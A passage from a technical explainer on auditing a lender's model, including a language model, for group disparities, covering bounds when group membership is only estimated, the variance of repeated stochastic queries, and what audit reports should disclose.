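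A small sample with known groups can narrow the range considerably. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, compute the weighted estimate and a second one, the slope of a regression of the decision on the probability of belonging to group 1. The true gap lies between the two if both of these relationships have the same sign:

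- among people with the same probability, the relationship between really belonging to group 1 and approval
- within each true group, the relationship between a higher probability and approval

The auditor checks the signs on the people whose group they know. In each of six states, with the group known for 1,500 of 150,000 voters, the resulting range contained the true gap, after allowing for sampling error. The ranges were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues. The check is needed because the range can miss the true gap when the signs differ. They differ for the second lender, and the two estimates, 0.18 and 1.15, are both above the true gap of 0.10. A small sample may also give the wrong sign when a relationship is weak.

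A range can still show that a disparity exists. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that the American tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although neither the researchers nor the authority knew anyone's race. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) derives ranges from separate datasets that share some variables, and in its tests these ranges contained the true values.

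*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) instead gives a single estimate, and its method clearly beat existing ones on North Carolina voter data. The method assumes that among people with the same race, location and other recorded traits, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. This assumption seems risky for a model that reads names, such as a language model that screens CVs.

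### When the model answers the same input differently

A language model may approve an application once and refuse it the next time, because it generates its output partly at random. Let πi be the probability that it approves applicant i. The gap is then the difference between the two groups' average probabilities. The variance of a single label from a random member of a group splits into two parts:

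p(1 − p) = Vb + Vw.

Vb is the variance of πi between people, and Vw is the average of πi(1 − πi), the variation between repeated answers about the same person. The usual formula already includes both, so an auditor who queries each random applicant once can use it unchanged.

If the auditor queries m applicants k times each, the variance of the group's estimated approval rate is

Vb/m + Vw/(mk).

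Suppose the lender's model always approves 52% of group 1, never approves 32%, and approves each of the other 16% half the time. Then the variance between people, Vb, is 0.20, and the average variance across repeat queries of the same person, Vw, is 0.04. With 1,000 labels, querying 1,000 people once gives an estimated approval rate with a variance of 0.00024, while querying 500 people twice gives 0.00044. When every label uses the same amount of the budget, it is always better to query someone new.

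Querying the same applicant more than once makes sense when new applicants are expensive to find. If finding a new applicant costs c times as much as a query, the best number of queries per applicant is about √(cVw/Vb), which is two when c = 20.

Repeating queries also makes sense when the pool runs out. If Vw is 0.04 in both groups and the auditor has queried all 1,000 people in the lender's file once, the estimated gap within the file still has a 95% margin of 0.031. Querying everyone three more times would halve that margin. To estimate Vw, the auditor can query a random subset of people twice and take half the share whose two answers differ.

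Counting ten answers about each of 100 people as 1,000 independent labels would make the standard error here almost three times too small. Recording each person's majority answer is also a mistake when the lender acts on a single answer. Suppose borderline applicants make up 16% of each group, and the model approves them 60% of the time in group 1 and 40% of the time in group 0. They then contribute 0.032 to the gap. With the majority of five answers, they would appear to contribute 0.058, and auditing more applicants would not remove the difference. Auditing the model with different instructions or randomness settings from the lender's can cause a similar fixed error.

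### What an audit report should state

An audit report should state which population the result describes, where and when the auditor obtained the pool, and how the pool differs from the people the model judges. If the auditor used weights, the report should give the estimate with and without them. It should also state how many people's group membership the auditor guessed, from what information, how often the guesses were wrong in each group, and whether the errors were related to the model's decisions. The overall accuracy of the guesses isn't enough, as the 90% example shows. If the model can give different answers to the same query, the report should give the model's version and settings, the number of queries per person, and how often repeated answers disagreed.

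The report should state the sampling margin and the allowance for bias separately, and explain where the allowance comes from. Suppose the lender's auditor observes a gap of 0.07 with 6,400 labels and believes the bias is at most 0.03 in either direction. The sampling margin alone gives a range of 0.046 to 0.094, and adding the allowance widens it to 0.016 to 0.124. Even with unlimited labels, the range would be 0.04 to 0.10, which still includes the tolerance of 0.05.

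If there are several sources of bias, the auditor should add up their allowances, because the errors may all go in the same direction. Once the total reaches the tolerance of 0.05, no number of labels can establish parity. The auditor would then do better to spend the money on a more representative pool or on finding out people's real groups.
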